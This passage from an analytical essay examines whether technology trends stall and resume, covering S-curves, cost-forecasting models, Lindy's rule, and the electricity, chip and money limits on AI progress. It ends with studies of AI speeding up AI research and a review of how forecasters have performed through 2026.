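| Incandescent lamps | Light per watt | 12% | 19.7 years |
| Light-emitting diodes | Light per watt | 40% | 3.6 years |
| Liquid-crystal displays | Pixels per square inch | 65% | 3.3 years |
| Magnetic storage | Data per square inch | 42% | 1.3 years |
| Optical storage | Data per square inch | 3.6-fold | 10.8 years |

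The study tested the step model by withholding the last five years of data and predicting them. Exponential curves had a median error of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 0.3 for S-curves and 0.20 for the step model. A forecast of no change came second, at 0.24. Many of the technologies did not take a step in those five years.

A period without improvement is weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit. Liquid-crystal displays overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated and lost their lead, then regained it after almost 20 years (Sood and Tellis, 2010, *Demystifying Disruption*).

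The method somewhat exaggerates the steps. If a company launches a better product every three years, the record is flat between launches even when the company's laboratory makes steady progress. The study also left out prices, so it counted no progress when a product became much cheaper without performing better.

In these data, the more technologies competed in a market, the smaller each one's steps were and the longer the waits between them. Sood and colleagues suggest that competing technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. This is only a correlation in six markets, but it is awkward for Kurzweil, who was reassured by the number of paradigms that could replace silicon. If there are many candidates, none of them may have enough support.

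### Measuring the job instead of the device

The engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee studied how well people could do a job with whatever technology was available, rather than tracking individual devices. In 2006 they applied this approach to storing, transporting and transforming information. Two years later they extended it to energy in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, building a database covering more than 100 years for each energy job.

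They found exponential improvement in both fields, at 19 to 37 percent a year for information and 3 to 13 percent for energy. Capability did not jump when one technology displaced another, and they saw no clear sign of levelling off. This is compatible with the steps that Sood and Tellis found, because one technology may improve while another is stalled, so the best available performance can rise more smoothly than any single technology's.

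This is the best cross-technology evidence for Kurzweil's view, but it has weaknesses. The information study appeared in 2006, too early to include the slowdown in disks or most of the stall in clock speeds. Its finding of steady progress over a century also conflicts with Nordhaus's data on computing costs. Magee (2008) said in a talk, *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, that Moore's forecast continued a trend that had already improved computing by seven orders of magnitude. Nordhaus's fitted rates imply that costs fell by about four orders of magnitude between 1910 and 1965, with nearly all of the fall after 1945. Magee and Nordhaus may have used different measures.

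A trend can also stop for years and still fit an exponential curve well. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), Magee, Basnet and colleagues examined 28 kinds of technology and found a high-quality exponential fit for every one. Their statistical tests included r², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, and they treated values above 0.7 as good. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years for ten years, stops for five and then doubles at the old rate for another ten. A straight line through its logarithm has an r² of 0.97. If the quantity grows for ten years and then stops completely for ten, r² is still 0.80.

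The work on long-run rates also helps answer whether Moore's law held only because the industry had agreed to make it hold. Magee counted more than 40 long-term cases of exponential progress, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, and said that nobody had forecast any except Moore's law. A shared target may have helped chipmakers, but exponential progress evidently does not require one.

Research spending doesn't explain the differences in speed either. In 1965 the chip, turbine and drug industries each spent between $125 million and $150 million on research. By 2004 they spent $28 billion, $9 billion and $51 billion respectively. Yet by Magee's measures chips had improved by about 35 percent a year, turbines by 4 percent and drugs by less than 1 percent. He suggests that chips improved faster because they get better as they get smaller, which leaves more room for improvement than making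 things bigger, and because engineers can develop and test their parts separately.

### Forecasting costs from past data

A straight line on an old chart shows that a trend existed, but not whether anyone could have relied on it at the time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests this by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from many points in the past, using only the data available at each point.

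Their model treats cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with a typical size of K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's improvement starts from that higher cost rather than from the old trend line.

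The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the average past change. If m is the number of yearly changes used to calculate that average, the expected squared error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term accounts for the new shock each future year adds. The second accounts for uncertainty in the drift, the estimated yearly change. Any error in that estimate is repeated every year, so its effect on the squared error grows with the square of the horizon. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 30 if the drift is estimated from five yearly changes and 13 if it is estimated from 33.

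Real costs depart slightly from the model because unusually good years tend to follow one another, which makes forecast errors larger. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their inputs were a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes. The table shows how the forecast is calculated from these figures.

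| Years ahead | Central forecast ($ per watt) | 95% range ($ per watt) | Possible error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20–1.25 | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.07–1.26 | 4.2-fold |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.01–1.07 | 9.6-fold |

The central forecast is that panel prices will fall by 86 percent in 20 years, but the forecast range for that date still includes prices above the starting price. A planner can be fairly confident that panels will get cheaper, but can say very little about how much.

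In the historical test, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were not significantly too optimistic or too pessimistic on average. Beyond that, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, though there is little data at those horizons. Simple extrapolation was therefore reasonable for about a decade ahead, as long as the forecast included a realistic error range.

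Technologies that improved faster were harder to forecast, since K tended to rise with the rate of improvement. In Farmer and Lafond's 20 years of data on hard disks, for example, costs fell by about 44 percent a year, with a K of 0.32. Their formulas then give a forecast of a 330-fold fall over the following ten years, with a 95 percent range from about 10-fold to 11,000-fold. At the rate Lauhoff and Shahidi measured during the plateau after 2012, costs fell only fourfold in ten years, which is outside even this wide range. One outcome in 20 should fall outside a 95 percent range, so a single miss does not refute the method.

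The random-walk model builds on a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues, who compared several forecasting formulas on much the same data. These included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best and that Moore's law was "not far behind". A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was far off in that test, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

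The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is total production, and x grows at a rate g, then cost falls at the steady rate b × g, as Moore's law predicts. The laws diverge only if production stops growing exponentially, in which case Wright's law predicts a slowdown and Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the same rate. Most of the historical data come from growing industries, so they provide little evidence about which prediction is right when an industry's growth falters.

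### What the samples leave out

All these studies depend on which technologies left good records. Farmer and Lafond say they chose their data mainly for availability. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. That made sense for a study of improving technologies, but they chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the start would not have had.

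The remaining 53 are also an odd mix, since 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are computing or electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

People tend to stop collecting data on a technology once it stops improving or disappears from the market. Suppose each technology has a 5 percent chance of stalling for good in any year, and nobody keeps records after it stalls. Only 36 percent would still be improving after 20 years. A researcher who required 20 years of data would study only those and conclude that technologies never stall in their first two decades.

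One way to reduce this bias is to include almost every technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts US patents into 1,757 technology domains and estimates how quickly each one improves. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, reports that the estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 288.8 percent for some network software. More than 60 percent of the domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, so they take at least six years to double. The trends that forecasters often cite, such as Moore's law, are therefore unusually fast. But Singh and colleagues inferred the rates from patents instead of measuring performance, and a single rate for each domain cannot reveal a stall. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports a narrower range, from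 3.1 to 65 percent a year, for domains where researchers have measured performance.

Histories of technology introduce a different bias, because they follow the successor that won. An account that runs from tubes to transistors to chips tends to leave out Josephson junctions and bubble memory. If ten candidates each have an independent 10 percent chance of replacing a stalled technology, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. Someone who reads only about the winner may think its success was predictable, although each candidate had a 90 percent chance of failing.

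This matters most to anyone betting on a particular candidate. Kurzweil's claim requires only one of them to succeed, so forgotten losers don't count against it when another technology took over the job. Evidence against it would come from cases where every candidate failed or nobody tried, but people seldom write histories of such cases as successions of paradigms.

### Records that stopped

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines cases in which progress in a technology stopped. In 11 series, including land speed, bridge spans and the efficiency of steam power plants, it found 23 periods of progress that lasted 20 years on average and 18 plateaus that lasted 21 years on average. For example, lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then progress stopped for 19 years. Progress resumed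 before the data ended in about 15 of the 18 plateaus.

These figures suggest that progress usually resumes, but after a much longer wait than the few months Alexander expects in AI. They probably overstate how common plateaus are, because AI Impacts was collecting examples of them and identified them by eye. Many of the series are also records for size or speed, which people pursue only while someone is willing to pay.

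The airspeed record that Alexander cites is a good example. The American SR-71 spy plane set it in 1976. At high speed, its jet engines worked partly as ramjets, using forward motion to compress incoming air. But engineers already knew how to go faster. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane launched from a bomber in flight, had flown at more than 7,200 kilometres per hour, about twice as fast.

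Few customers needed that speed. Satellites could photograph foreign territory without risking a pilot, and airlines found that most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a fast flight. From 1976, Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the speed of other airliners, but it burned a lot of fuel, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. When Concorde retired in 2003, no equally fast airliner replaced it. Astral Codex Ten argues that an engineer could have worked out the engines' limit and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step, though extrapolating the speed record would have revealed neither.

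Nails reached a plateau for more ordinary reasons. Brian Potter's *The Origins of Efficiency* uses them as an example of a succession of S-curves that ended. Blacksmiths once forged each nail by hand. In the late eighteenth century, machines began cutting nails from iron plate, and a century later other machines began making them from steel wire. Tracing prices back to 1695, the economist Daniel Sichel found that the price of nails fell by about 90% relative to other goods between the late 1700s and the mid-twentieth century. Their relative price has risen since then.

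In 1810 nails accounted for about 0.4 percent of the American economy, so a cheaper way to make them was worth a lot of money. By the time wire nails had matured, spending on nails was a tiny share of the economy and much of their remaining cost was the steel, so a new manufacturing method could have saved little. Nail guns did help carpenters, because they drive nails much faster than a hammer. They partly offset the rising price of nails, but only if the measure is changed to include the labour of driving them.

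## Whether the record applies to AI's present limits

AI companies would have strong reason to look for another method if progress stalled, unlike nail makers, who had little reason to once nails were cheap. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, puts spending on AI data centres at about $800 billion a year. Scott Alexander argued in two May 2026 essays that neither S-curves nor the need for a new paradigm is a good reason to expect a long delay.

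### Lindy's rule

Alexander's first essay on Astral Codex Ten relies on Lindy's rule, the assumption that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Suppose someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the process is T years old, it ends within the next t years only if that fraction is above T/(T + t), so

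chance of ending within t years = t / (T + t)

Alexander dates the start of the current AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula gives a 2/9 (22 percent) chance that the trend ends within two years, and an even chance that it lasts at least another seven.

His second essay, also on Astral Codex Ten, uses the rule to estimate how long the next big advance will take. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after just over five years. He concludes that people who think human-level AI requires a new paradigm cannot assume it is far away.

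The 22 percent depends on which version of the rule he means. His formula makes the median remaining life equal to the present age, but he also says that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that a rule about averages requires lifetimes to follow a power law. If the average remaining life equals the present age, T, the chance of surviving another t years is the square of T/(T + t). Under that version, a seven-year trend has a 40 percent chance of ending within two years.

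The choice of start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years (median version) | Chance of ending within two years (average version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

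Alexander says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, which would start the clock in 2024 and give an even chance of another change within two years. That change could be another acceleration, because the rule does not predict a direction. The forecast for new paradigms also depends on the starting date. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes reasoning in 2024, which would give another advance of that size a 25 percent chance of arriving within eight months.

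The rule also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing except the trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied his version of the rule to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave even odds that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves examines the assumption by applying Gott's formula to a woman on her 50th birthday. The formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150, which is absurd because we know how long people live.

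Caves shows that the usual derivation of the formula requires a particular starting belief, under which a lifespan of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000. In his own analysis, learning a thing's age rules out shorter lifespans but doesn't change the relative odds of the longer ones. Someone who expected in 2019 that shortages of power and money would slow AI around 2030 therefore has no reason to move that date just because the trend has survived for seven years.

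Alexander reserves the rule for "conditions of true ignorance" and says it is better to understand the process behind a trend. He is mainly challenging people who predict that AI will stop short of some level but offer no model of why. The challenge is fair, but the 22 percent is a poor forecast because nobody is that ignorant about AI. Researchers can measure the supplies of electricity, chips and money it depends on.

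### A pause of a few months

Alexander's stronger claim, that a stall would last only a few months, assumes that companies already have candidate replacements, that they can quickly find one that works, and that growth will then resume from the same point at the same rate.

Past cases support his point about candidates. Researchers demonstrated perpendicular recording on disks 29 years before it went on sale, and fin-shaped transistors 23 years before they did. But a candidate can take decades to become ready. Seagate was already working on heat-assisted recording before disk progress stalled, and still took about 15 years after the stall to ship it in volume.

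Alexander also expects that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If he is right, the new paradigms will be underdeveloped when companies need them, as silicon's rivals were. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten disagreed, saying that companies in a race are probably working hard on every approach.

The record gives little support for a wait of only a few months. IBM's largest mainframes took three or four years to regain their previous peak. Graphics processors took at least eight years to restore fast growth in matrix arithmetic, and speech recognition was stuck for about ten. Hard disks and single-processor speed still have not recovered. Transistors, upright recording, stacked flash and reasoning models left no visible gap, but all were working before the old method had clearly stalled. A pause of months is plausible if a successor is nearly ready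 when language models stall, but unlikely if the search has to start then.

Alexander has a good reason to expect a new paradigm to arrive faster in AI than in hardware. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company could train a new kind of model at full size soon after inventing it. Each new paradigm in disks and chips needed new materials and factory equipment. Speech recognition is a closer comparison because its new method was mainly software, but the field waited ten years for that method with far fewer researchers and much less computing power than AI companies have today. Those companies would probably need less time, though no past case shows how much less.

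The record is mixed on Alexander's assumption that a trend restarts at the same point and rate. IBM's first CMOS mainframe was a sixth as powerful as the machine it followed, and the first heat-assisted disks held little more than ordinary ones. Reasoning models did better than the assumption requires, starting from a higher level and then improving faster.

Readers of the second essay gave a reason why the next successor might start lower. The weights of today's models stay fixed after release, so a model does not keep learning from its work as an employee does. One reader cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that developers cannot add continual learning to a system that learned by imitation, and must instead train a system to learn continually from the start. If so, the successor could not build on what language models have already learned. Another reader replied that the obstacle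 may be commercial, because a company that releases a new model every couple of months gains little from letting the old one keep learning. Nobody has yet settled the question by building such a system at full scale.

### The case for trusting the curve

Other forecasters defend extrapolation without claiming to be ignorant of the causes. They point out that sceptics are often right that a particular technology is nearing its limits, but wrong about the overall trend because an unexpected alternative takes over. Obstacles are easy to see, while many of the ways round them have not been invented yet. Lasting forces such as customer demand also encourage people to look for alternatives. These forecasters give some weight to the overall curve even when they cannot say what will keep it rising.

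Critics reply that a stack of S-curves can have flat stretches of any length between them. The defenders concede that growth will vary and claim only that people who study particular causes tend to exaggerate the obstacles. That claim is much weaker than Alexander's because it allows for a halt of several years. Critics also ask which trends the defenders mean when they say extrapolation has worked well. Anyone who extended Spain's economic growth from 2009 would have been badly wrong for much of the following decade.

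A more cautious view starts from the fact that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. A population of 1,000 people growing by 0.9 percent a year would match the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. Knowing that a trend must eventually slow, however, is almost no help in predicting when. One forecaster who takes this view leans slightly towards expecting early slowdowns, but thinks that knowing the mechanism behind a trend is usually much more informative. For AI, that means looking at the resources its growth consumes.

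### Electricity, chips, data and money

The supplies that AI depends on are growing at very different rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Tokens that users request | about 10-fold |
| Memory bandwidth of all AI chips | 4.1-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.4-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Electrical power of US AI data centres, projected for 2025–2030 | 1.6-fold |

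Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) gives the first three rates. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the fourth, and the last follows from Horton's figures. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total computing capacity will eventually slow to the same rate. It may already have done so, since Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

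**Electricity** depends most on construction. Horton reports a projection that American AI data centres will go from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. Another five years at that growth rate would take them to 500 gigawatts, which would require more electricity than all American customers now buy. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, cites Goldman Sachs estimates that proposed power stations and storage projects totalling about 2,600 gigawatts, more than twice the American grid's existing capacity, are waiting to connect to it, and that the median project takes about five years from application to operation. Many of the waiting projects may never be built, and a typical project that applies now would open around 2031.

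Local opposition is also slowing construction. By October 2026, developers had cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects that year, and Goldman linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Large technology companies are considering paying for power stations and transmission lines themselves. More efficient chips and models would let companies do more with each gigawatt, but new projects would still need power lines and permits.

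**Chips and memory** depend on both factories and methods. Epoch AI estimated that if all of Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025 ran one large open model, they could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long ones that AI agents often make. Long requests use much more memory bandwidth because the model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read and has to fetch them again for every new token. Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Even if supply were five times demand, annual growth of tenfold in demand and 3.4-fold in supply would use up the surplus in about 18 months.

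Software can relieve some of this shortage. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises total output to 1.6 to 2 times its previous level. At the growth rates above, a twofold gain covers about eight months of the gap between demand and supply. Developers can also compress the stored results. But making more memory chips, and more of the packaging that joins them to processors, requires factory capacity. *Is AI Overhyped?*, a forum discussion, relays a claim by the journalist Alex Reisner that technology companies may be buying 70 percent of the world's high-end memory. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it fits the price rises of 2025 and 2026.

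**Data** is the easiest limit for new methods to bypass. Better text selection and reasoning training have already reduced developers' need for more human writing. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways around data shortages, but that nobody knows how long they can continue. Shortages remain difficult to overcome for work whose quality is hard to check.

**Money** depends on customers and lenders. Goldman expects $7.6 trillion of capital spending on computing, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031. Starting from Horton's $800 billion a year, spending would reach that total by growing about 18 percent a year. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent 32 to 49 percent a year, companies could buy 1.6 to 1.8 times as much computing power each year as the year before, well below the present 2.5 times. This is a rough guide, because the two spending estimates may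 not cover the same things. Goldman also expects debt to pay for about 35 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, which makes the plans more vulnerable if construction is late or lenders lose confidence.

Spending has grown much faster in AI than in earlier computing. The research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold in 43 years. The hardware cost of the leading AI machine has grown 1.9-fold a year, a rate that would raise it 18-fold in four and a half years. This growth pays for work on several possible successors at once, but AI companies cannot nearly double their spending every year for much longer, whereas chipmakers could rely on rising budgets for decades.

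### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in computing power would delay AI. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. When all of these grow steadily,

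growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training computation rises 1 percent, λ measures how much experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic. If horizons double every seven months while computing power grows fourfold a year, slowing the growth in computing power to twofold a year would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. Better algorithms do not make up the difference, because their progress slows too.

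To test the theoretical model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with training computation in roughly a straight line, as the theoretical model requires, though they levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited.

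They then used OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. On that basis, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 percent seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

These dates already look too late. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would grow from a working week, which GPT-6 Astra has reached, to a working month around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Epoch AI also observed that models recently improved without much growth in training computation, which suggests that progress is less closely tied to computation than the equation implies. However, the equation also counts computation used for experiments.

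The calculation is still a useful warning about successor methods. A new method that depends on more computing power, as pretraining and reasoning training both did, would not restore the old growth rate if the supply of computing power had slowed. The main way to avoid that conclusion is to reject the model's assumption that computing power, rather than research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms.

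### AI that does AI research

No earlier computing technology did much of the research on its own successor. Engineers used computers to design chips, but people chose the ideas and experiments. METR's study of Anthropic suggests this has begun to change. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of AI abilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

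METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed when it began. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their actual abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations.

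Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate would require a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

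research progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Two to three times the progress with the same computers requires four to nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much AI could shorten the search for a successor. Ten times the labour on the same computers would make research about 3.2 times as fast, so a ten-year search would take a little over three years. This is the best argument for expecting shorter gaps in AI than in the past, but it leaves out the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

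It also assumes that AI is as good at finding a new paradigm as at refining the present one. Some of Alexander's readers think language models are poor at producing ideas that break with established patterns. The algorithms that OpenAI's models discovered in late 2026 are evidence against this, though a computer can check a proof much more easily than it can judge whether a new kind of AI is promising. And if language models stalled, the AI researchers built from them would also stop improving, when companies needed them most.

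### How forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, had expected the least progress. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred.

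| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
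| AI solves a mathematics problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd says many of his forecasts were too low because he placed them halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. This supports the people who extrapolated the recent trend, but only for a period in which AI did not stall, so it doesn't show how quickly AI would recover from a stall. A similar review of clock speeds in 2003 would probably also have favoured the people who extended the trend, which ended a year later.

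The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its expectations more sharply. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 percent. They also expected growth in training computation and human staff to slow. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier.

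METR's study changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4 percent. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

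Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the automated researcher. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. These methods agree fairly well, but several use the same reports from Anthropic, so they are not independent, and some extend trends that are only about a year old. When a model gives a result less than a 4 percent chance, the model or the measurement may be wrong, and METR considers its measurement very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues have not established why their model missed the acceleration.

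If they are right, AI will take over its own research about four years before a typical power project applying for a grid connection today starts running.
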